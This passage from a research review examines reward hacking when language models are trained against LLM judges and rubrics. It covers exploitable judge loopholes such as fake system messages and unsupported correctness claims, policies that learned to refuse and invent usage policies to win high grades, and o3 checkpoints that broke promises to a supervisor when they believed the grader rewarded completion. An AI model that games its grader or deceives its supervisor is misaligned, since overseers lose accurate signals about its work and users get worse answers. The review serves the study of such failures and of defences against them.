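In the same experiments, randomly changing a third of the training labels left the trend intact. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found similar tolerance to noise in the reward itself. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on short Python problems, where unit tests gave the reference score. For each prompt, with some probability, they reversed every test result for all the programs the policy had written.

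Training with correct rewards raised the score from 0.49 to 0.89. With a 20% chance of reversal, the final score was within one percentage point of 0.89, though the confidence interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. With a 30% chance, it was about two points lower than with correct rewards. A reversal exactly reverses the training signal, so with probability p of reversal, the average signal keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2p times its original size, or 60% at p = 0.2. Noise that affected individual programs or tests did somewhat more harm at the same rate.

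This tolerance depends on drawing the errors afresh each time. No type of program consistently gets undeserved credit, so the policy has nothing to learn from the errors. An LLM judge, however, tends to repeat its mistakes. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted their results, the best score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each judge's figure comes from a single run, and the judges also differ in accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from persistent errors. Even so, an error rate alone is not enough to predict the outcome of training.

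### Adding a known bias to a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built a persistent error into the reward. In their environment, CHERRL, two judges, both Qwen3.5-27B, evaluate every output. The clean judge scores it from 0 to 1 against the task's rubric. The biased judge adds a bonus of 0.5 when it detects one particular feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains with GRPO on the sum of the score and the bonus.

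The four features were certain words (lexical bias), a fixed structure (format), warm closing phrases (tone), and praise of the response within the response (self-praise). Wang and colleagues tried each on two task sets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, for eight runs in total.

In this design, only the added error is known. The quality of the output is not, because the clean score still comes from an LLM judge and includes any flaws that judge already had. To check the clean score, two of the researchers scored outputs from 24 training steps by hand, using the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That is close, but an average over several runs could hide larger errors on outputs from late in a hacked run, which matter most.

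Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which both the gap between the rewarded score and the clean score is noticeable and the feature is common among the top-scoring outputs. They repeated the calculation with twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. By this measure, the policy hacked the reward in six of the eight runs.

| Training tasks | Added bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark for the same kind of task | Arena-Hard |
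|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | none | – | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct | lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | none | – | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench | tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| HealthBench | lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

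The odds ratio is the odds that a good output has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An output counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. The ratio of 0.53 for self-praise means that its odds were about half as high among good outputs as among poor ones. Within each set of tasks, features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good work it accompanies, so the feature is already common when the policy begins to gain reward from the bonus. When a feature appears mostly in poor outputs, the bonus first has to outweigh their low clean scores.

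If this is right, the most dangerous biases are the hardest to notice in ordinary validation, because the outputs they favor mostly deserve a high score anyway. The evidence is thin, though. With three biases per set of tasks, both orderings would be right by chance one time in 36. The odds ratio also depends on the steps it is measured over. For format on VerInstruct, it is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. The size of the bonus matters too, since raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the lexical bias on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70. A real judge may have many weaker biases, some of them only on certain topics, and tests with a single large bonus are weak evidence of how fast a policy would find those.

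The policy did not learn to exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, and the rewarded and clean scores stayed close together. Wang and colleagues suspect that warm closings are too rare in replies to technical instructions, and rigid structures too rare in medical answers, for the policy to discover the bonus during training, but they did not test this with longer runs. The format may also be hard to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it succeeded in 66% of attempts at the format and at least 95% for each of the other three. The judge was as biased in these two runs as in the other six, so a run without hacking is not evidence that the judge is sound.

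Hacking lowered benchmark scores. The same-task benchmark for the VerInstruct models was IFBench, which tests whether a response meets constraints that code can check. The hacked models scored 6 to 10 points below the model trained without an added bias, and also below the original Qwen3-4B, which scored 31.7. On HealthBench, the hacked models scored 3 to 11 points below the model trained without an added bias, but two of them still beat the original model's 42.8. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking by comparing a policy with its starting point, so those two would not count as cases of reward hacking on this measure.

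On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a language model to compare answers, the damage often didn't show. Four of the six hacked models scored higher than their clean-trained counterparts or at most 0.1 points lower. The VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself had the worst result of all on IFBench but the best of its group on Arena-Hard. A developer who checked these models only with Arena-Hard would have missed most of the problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same features as the biased judge. Arena-Hard may instead test abilities that the hacking left intact, and scores near 10 also had little room to fall.

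Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the onset of hacking in training logs. It is given the prompts, outputs, rubrics and rewarded scores, but not the clean scores. It found a hacking pattern in all six runs and dated the onset to within 16 steps in five of them. Moya and colleagues proved that a record of outputs and verdicts can't reveal whether accepted outputs are correct. The agent's results are consistent with that proof because it relies on its own assumptions about which styles are suspicious. These work for repeated words and self-praise but would not help with a plausible wrong answer. The evaluation left out the two runs without hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

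### Which of a judge's own flaws a policy finds

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied flaws that judges already had. They used mathematics problems with whole-number answers and took the reference score from a rule-based checker. The checker agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five had correct answers that were not in the required format. Seven language models served as judges in different runs, each comparing the policy's answer with the correct one. In every run, the judge's verdict was the only reward.

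Earlier work had shown that such judges sometimes accept responses with no mathematical content. Lyu and colleagues grouped these responses into 14 patterns, including stray symbols, gibberish, an opening phrase with no reasoning after it, unsupported claims of correctness, and fake system messages. They measured each judge's false-accept rate for each pattern on 471 problems. xVerify accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, while other judges accepted some patterns on most problems.

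A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates. With 256 outputs per training step,

exposure = 256 × (share of outputs with the pattern) × (false-accept rate of the pattern)

This is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training. The following figures come from two runs with the same judge.

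| Run | Pattern | Share of outputs | False-accept rate | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of special expertise | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes, at step 60 |
| A | Proof announced but not given | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| B | Proof announced but not given | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes, at step 60 |
| B | Imitation of a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

In run A, the policy first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often, and in run B, it first exploited the pattern it produced less often. Neither the judge's acceptance rate nor the policy's production rate would have been enough on its own to predict which pattern the policy exploited first in both runs.

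The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so the researchers seeded them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. In the main runs, each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated among the patterns from one starting policy to the next. Rotating the shares separates the effect of how often the policy produces a pattern from the effect of how readily a judge accepts it.

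There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each, three of them without seeding. Lyu and colleagues count a pattern as exploited once the share of test outputs that contain it, are wrong and still pass the judge has risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-accept rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. Five of the 12 runs used judges that the researchers had set aside for testing the method. In six further runs with only two seeded patterns each, including A and B above, predictions based on exposure were correct every time.

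The false-accept rate is a better guide to which patterns a policy will exploit at all. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, when one exploited and one unexploited pattern were picked at random, the exploited one had the higher exposure 97% of the time and the higher false-accept rate 94% of the time. An audit of the judge alone therefore finds most of the dangerous flaws, but often gets their order wrong.

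Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. The first exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took. The predicted ranges recorded before training were wide, such as steps 44 to 153 for run A. All nine patterns that exposure had correctly predicted, in the six two-pattern runs and in three of the four runs described next, appeared within their ranges.

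In those four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after finding a flaw. The policy exploited another pattern each time, and in three runs it was the predicted one. Blocking the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. Exposure at the start also does not predict what happens later. Several policies switched to a second pattern that the judge accepted more often, once the first had become so common that it no longer stood out from the rest of its group.

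### Why accuracy on ordinary outputs did not help

One judge is a small DeepSeek reasoning model, and another is the same model fine-tuned as a verifier. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%, averaged over correct and wrong answers). On hard problems, however, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

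Accuracy did not predict which of the more accurate judges would be exploited either. xVerify was 98.5% accurate and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 98.7%, so both would pass any normal validation. No policy exploited xVerify, but the policy exploited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in both of its two-pattern runs. Ordinary validation would probably not have revealed this difference, because at the policy's natural rate a sample of 1,000 outputs has only about a 10% chance of containing one of the 14 patterns. This is the rare-pattern problem from the first section, demonstrated with real judges and a known correct answer. The result also limits the earlier finding that proxies with equal validation loss were equally robust. Those proxies shared a design and learned from the same gold model, whereas these judges had different training and different weaknesses.

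### Hard prompts

All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty, and in seven of them the policy exploited a pattern in the run on hard problems but not in the run on easy ones.

Much of this happens because GRPO compares each output's reward with those of the other outputs in its group. If the judge accepts only one of eight outputs, that output's reward is about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. If it accepts six of eight, each accepted output is only about 0.5 above. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted around a fifth of the outputs on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. A pattern that a judge wrongly accepts 61% of the time therefore does much better than the average output on hard problems and slightly worse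 on easy ones, where the policy usually gets more reward by solving the problem.

Lyu and colleagues turned this into a second score, which compares a pattern's false-accept rate with the judge's acceptance rate on the starting policy's outputs. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did, mainly because it gave lower ranks to patterns that looked dangerous on easy problems but never spread. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. This is still a practical concern because developers train on problems that their models can't yet solve reliably, where an undeserved pass affects training most.

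### Seeding and scale

None of the three unseeded main runs showed any exploitation, although they used the most vulnerable of the seven judges. In a further unseeded run against the fine-tuned verifier, only five of 76,800 sampled responses contained a pattern. Without seeding, therefore, these policies would not have found the flaws within 300 steps. In most of the main runs, seeded examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, a far larger share than one would expect in real data. The share was a more realistic 3% to 3.8% in the six two-pattern runs, and exploitation came sooner in them than predicted from the main runs.

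The unseeded runs are weak evidence that such judges are safe to train against. If the policy produced the known patterns at its natural rate and the judge accepted every instance, it would take about 2.2 million outputs, or 8,400 steps of this size, to collect 234 undeserved rewards. Longer runs with larger batches can produce that many outputs. A larger policy may also tend to produce different responses at the start of training. The study counts only responses that consist mainly of one of the 14 known patterns, so it would miss a wrong solution that looks like ordinary mathematics and still passes the judge. The policies here had 1.5 billion parameters, and those in CHERRL had 4 billion. More capable models can write much more convincing wrong answers, so such answers may matter more for them than empty or formulaic responses.

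## Training against a judge and re-grading with stronger judges

No program can check the quality of most of what LLM judges grade, such as long answers to medical questions. Researchers therefore train a policy against one judge and have stronger judges re-grade the same outputs. The stronger judges replace the gold model, but their own errors matter because the aim is now to learn what people would think of the answers.

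At the data company Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Every prompt has its own rubric. For each criterion k with weight wₖ, the judge decides whether it holds (gₖ = 1) or not (gₖ = 0), and the reward is

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|

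A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. The rubrics in this experiment have only positive weights, so the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge credits. If the judge credits criteria worth 7 out of 10 points, the reward is 0.7.

In each field, one policy was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the outputs with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Each panel member matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The first three columns of figures below compare the training judges with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained policy.

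| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel | Judge credits, panel rejects | Judge rejects, panel credits | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

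### New credits that the panel rejects

The exploitation rate in the last column measures only what the policy has just learned. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to the same 300 test prompts and identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

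The exploitation rate is the share of the judge's credits that the panel rejects, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that judge and panel disagree on 65% of all criteria. A judge with good agreement can start with a high exploitation rate. For example, the untrained policy meets only about a quarter of the medical criteria by the panel's count. If GPT-4o-mini misses 6.8 of those 25 percentage points and wrongly credits another 10.3, it credits 28.5% of all criteria. Of those credits, 36% are wrong, even though 83% of its verdicts are right.

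The rate can also rise while the number of false credits stays the same. For example, if the first period brings 39 false credits and 61 genuine ones, and a later period brings 39 false and 21 genuine, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. Some of the rise under GPT-4o-mini may have happened this way, because the panel's score leveled off during training. But the training judge's score kept climbing after that, so false credits must have accumulated.

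Using a larger policy did not prevent exploitation. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter one, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Training against the weak judge still improved the policy by the panel's standard. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, and in science it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. Results were similar on HealthBench, which has rubrics written by physicians, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text says a quarter). The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The main harm from the weak judge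 was thus a lower and earlier peak. Each setting had only one training run, so we don't know how much these curves vary by chance.

### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 false credits by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them, for instance one that gave two examples when the criterion required three. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

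GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policies wrote more and more answers that came close to a criterion without meeting it, and apparently found no unusual trick. A hurried human grader might well pass many of those answers too.

The sorting method could not reveal the panel's mistakes, because GPT-5.4, itself a panel member, had to begin its one-sentence explanation of each case by stating that the training judge failed. Whether an implied statement should count depends partly on how strict the grading is, and a human expert might side with the lenient judge in some of these cases.

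### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and let it write ten answers to each test prompt. Then they computed how probable the same policy finds each answer when it can't see the rubric and when it can. The self-internalization gap is the average difference,

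Δ = (log-probability per token without the rubric) − (log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy's outputs without the rubric become more like those it produces when given the rubric. Multiplied by −1, the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between these two output distributions.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. On the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak had a small advantage. It lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

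The method works because the policy understands the rubric better than it follows it unprompted. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 from the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice what any amount of training against the weak judge achieved without the rubric, so the gap is measured against a good target. Moya and colleagues' result still applies, since the gap depends only on the policy, the prompts and the rubrics. If the policy misread a criterion in the same way as the judge, the gap could close while the errors grew. The gap also can't show that the rubric is missing something.

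### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this with the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B. That policy's self-internalization gap had kept improving until the end of training. The panel of three models compared the policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

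The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions without the rubric. The last column shows the same comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
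| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

This is probably because a rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain but can hardly list every way it could be misleading or tedious. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing a fact, a disclaimer or some formatting. Only 8.6% was on absence criteria, which require the answer to be free of errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved the most, from 26% to 60%.

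The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria were longer and contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was nearly the same. So the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by retraining with a more balanced rubric. The decline was milder on HealthBench's prompts, whose own rubrics give absence criteria 22.5% of the weight, but those prompts also differ in other ways.

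Even in the comparison without a rubric, the panel had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they penalize what the rubric encouraged, so the size of the reversal depends on them. Patients or doctors might value completeness more.

A better judge helped with both problems. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the loss in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the best of the four policies still won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

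Human agreement with the judge doesn't always reveal rubric failure. If people check the judge's grades one criterion at a time, agreement can stay high throughout training because the judge is applying the criteria as written. The failure shows up only when people also say which whole answer they prefer.

Some rubrics reward false statements, especially when a language model wrote the rubric. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models a question along with evidence that can't answer it, and asked them to write a grading rubric. One task was to give the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, though the evidence included no prevention trials. The rubric gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%". An answer that a model wrote to suit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence supports no estimate scored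 36. Across eleven rubric-writing models, this kind of attack succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the same kind of training with two judges and then tried to slow the hacking. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward for policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policies' answers to new prompts from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, a science benchmark. The gold judge costs at least 20 times as much per token, so it was used only for these checks.

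Yang and colleagues tracked four measures: the gold judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge credits ("overclaim"), and the training reward, which shows whether a remedy merely slows learning. They base their case on whether the scores rise or fall over training. A training judge that is always 20 points too generous would produce a gap, but it could not make the gold score fall while the training judge's score rises. A gold judge whose errors change with the policy's style could produce that pattern, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

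With the 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. By then, every ResearchQA answer hit the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The criterion-level counts at step 600 are enough to calculate the two judges' agreement on heavily optimized outputs, with the gold judge as the reference.

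| Test set | Criteria hidden in training | Training judge credits | Gold judge credits | Agreement | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | none | 87.7% | 48.7% | 56.0% | 81% |
| HealthBench-Hard | about half | 87.1% | 52.3% | 59.0% | 79% |
| ResearchQA | none | 89.5% | 46.0% | 56.5% | 80% |
| ResearchQA | about half | 88.3% | 53.4% | 65.2% | 74% |

On HealthBench-Hard, two judges with these pass rates would agree on 49% of criteria by chance, so 56% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.14. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the Scale AI panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, but the 56% and 82.9% figures aren't directly comparable because the policy, rubrics and reference judge all differ. Earlier in Yang and colleagues' run, the gap between the judges' scores was already 29 points, compared with 44 at its widest.

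The remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. All answers to the same prompt face the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Let f be the fraction removed and δₖ the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion k and its group's average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's expected advantage over the group shrinks to 1 − f times its original size, which the division then undoes. What remains is noise with variance

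f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

If an answer leads its group by 10 points because of one criterion worth 10 points, hiding half the rubric gives that lead a standard deviation of 5 points. If the lead comes from ten criteria worth one point each, the standard deviation is only 1.6. The reward is therefore less reliable for a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion than for broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

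Hiding about half the rubric criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, by 2.0 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7.0 on ResearchQA. The training reward hardly changed. Peak scores were about the same whether or not criteria were hidden, so the benefit is a slower decline. On ResearchQA, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were hidden. Hiding 60% was slightly worse than hiding nothing, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to define a good answer.

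Hiding criteria individually is less effective when several reward the same thing. If two such criteria each have a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. It raised the gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points compared with ordinary dropout.

The smaller gains are uncertain. Yang and colleagues repeated only one configuration, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. Its two runs with ordinary dropout averaged 26.2 and 23.1, so chance can evidently produce differences of three points. The run without dropout averaged 23.2. The 2.8-point advantage for Block Dropout comes from the later pair of runs, and in the earlier pair Block Dropout was 1.1 points worse. The larger gains on ResearchQA at 8 billion parameters are more convincing.

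Dropout, which hides some of the criteria, makes an incomplete rubric harder to exploit but does not add the missing criteria. It also would not remove the flaw in CHERRL, which is a hidden bonus in the judge.

### Policies that fool the stronger judge too

Re-grading fails if the policy learns an exploit that works on both judges. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, their gold judge. Small judges that gave a score directly led to ordinary reward hacking, and the gold score fell. Small judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that the gold judge rated very highly, but these policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

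The same trick worked on GPT-4.1. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several frontier models. The small judges with and without reasoning had agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree on ordinary outputs, so that test did little to predict how differently they would behave in training. GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong training judge at Scale AI, where no such collapse occurred. One possible reason is that a refusal can't meet a criterion such as "lists at least three symptoms", whereas Liu and colleagues' judges gave each answer a single overall score.

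A policy may also learn to infer what any given grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and tested for it in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. The copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Preferences about trivial matters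 of coding style showed a similar trend over training. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. If the tendency is more general, re-grading with a new judge is a weaker check than it seems, because a policy that can guess what the new judge rewards may adapt to it without further training.

### Can a panel of models stand in for people?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 individual criteria in each field as met or not met. They report macro-F1, which averages the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for "met" verdicts with the F1 score for "not met" verdicts. A judge that passes everything therefore scores badly. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, within the range that other studies report for agreement between human graders.

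The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, so the experts support the panel over the weak judge, but by a modest margin. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, almost the same as the panel, so when the panel rejects a credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, there is little reason to expect an expert to side with the panel. The steady exploitation rate of 15% to 28% under GPT-OSS-120B may largely reflect borderline cases.

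Mahmoud and colleagues consider their exploitation rates a lower bound, because a credit counts as false only if all three models reject it. That would hold if unanimous rejections were nearly always right, but a macro-F1 of about 80 doesn't establish this. The experts had also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, on different prompts and rubrics. The panel was therefore validated on ordinary outputs and then used to grade optimized ones, a limitation that applies to any judge.

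Three models that agree are worth less than three independent opinions, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry as much evidence as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51, even when they were unanimous. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of three is worth 1.7 judges, and no number of additional ones could bring it above 2.6. The Scale AI panel's own error correlation is unknown.

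Judges can also share a view of quality that differs from the human one, which matters more than shared random errors would. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The figures below are average correlations between pairs of raters.

| What they rated | Judge with judge | Human with human | Judge with human |
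|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

If judges and humans were all measuring the same quality with some noise, the last column should be close to the geometric mean of the other two, about 0.36 for the first two rows. The actual values are far lower, so the judges' agreement with one another partly reflects something they share that the humans don't. On health questions, for example, the judges' scores reflected medical completeness, while people gave weight to whether the advice was affordable and reassuring. The gap is much smaller for task quality, which the benchmark defines through checkable requirements, with an expected value of 0.50 and an actual value of 0.418.

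Averaging more judges removes their individual noise but not the preferences they share. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited number of judges of this kind and found that, on the two subjective measures, the average would still match the other raters slightly less well than a single human does. For linguistic acceptability, their figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.40 for the unlimited panel, 0.43 for one human, and 0.25 for one judge, so a panel is a clear improvement on a single judge even when its members share a bias. Choosing models from different families, as Scale AI did, may not remove the shared preferences, because the closest pairs of judges in a separate comparison came from different companies.

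The Scale AI study's evidence that GPT-4o-mini gave false credits is stronger than its evidence that people would prefer the untrained model's answers. Both findings depend on the panel of models. Models and people mostly agree on checkable questions, and whether an answer states a particular fact is close to one, but they differ on which of two medical answers is better overall. If models value completeness more than people do, a human panel might have preferred the untrained model by an even larger margin, but only human graders could confirm that.

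The exact percentages also depend on which model does the checking. Qin and colleagues held fixed 45 rubrics, the answers written to exploit them and the judge's scores, and changed only the configuration of the model that checks whether an answer misuses the evidence. The measured attack success rate was 33.3% with one configuration, 75.6% with another and 66.7% with a third. The two stricter checkers flagged every answer that the most lenient one did, so the three differed mainly in how strict they were. This makes exploitation rates hard to compare across studies, but a difference between two policies graded by the same panel is more trustworthy.

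## Selecting and rewriting outputs by judge score, without training

A developer can use a judge to choose among drafts or guide revisions without changing the model's weights. This applies less optimization pressure than thousands of training steps, but the judge has to distinguish between several similar outputs for the same input, which ordinary validation rarely tests.

### Revising tables on a judge's feedback

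Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested this on a task with known answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted 476 table images from financial reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from mixed documents (OmniDocBench) into HTML. The same model then judged each output without seeing the correct answer, scoring it from 0 to 100 and listing errors. The generator used that list to revise the table. The first output and seven revisions gave eight versions of every table.

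Kim compared each version with the dataset's reference HTML using TEDS, a similarity measure based on tree edit distance. It treats a table as a tree in which rows branch into cells, and finds the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and changes that turns one tree into the other:

TEDS = 1 − (edit distance) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

A cell with partly wrong text counts as a fraction of an edit. A perfect match scores 1, and a 50-node table that needs five full edits scores 0.9.

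On FinTabNet, the revisions lowered average TEDS from 0.792 to 0.772, and 44% of the drop came with the first revision. On OmniDocBench, the average hardly changed, although about a quarter of the tables got worse and a fifth got better. The next table gives the average change from the first version under different ways of choosing among the eight versions.

| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
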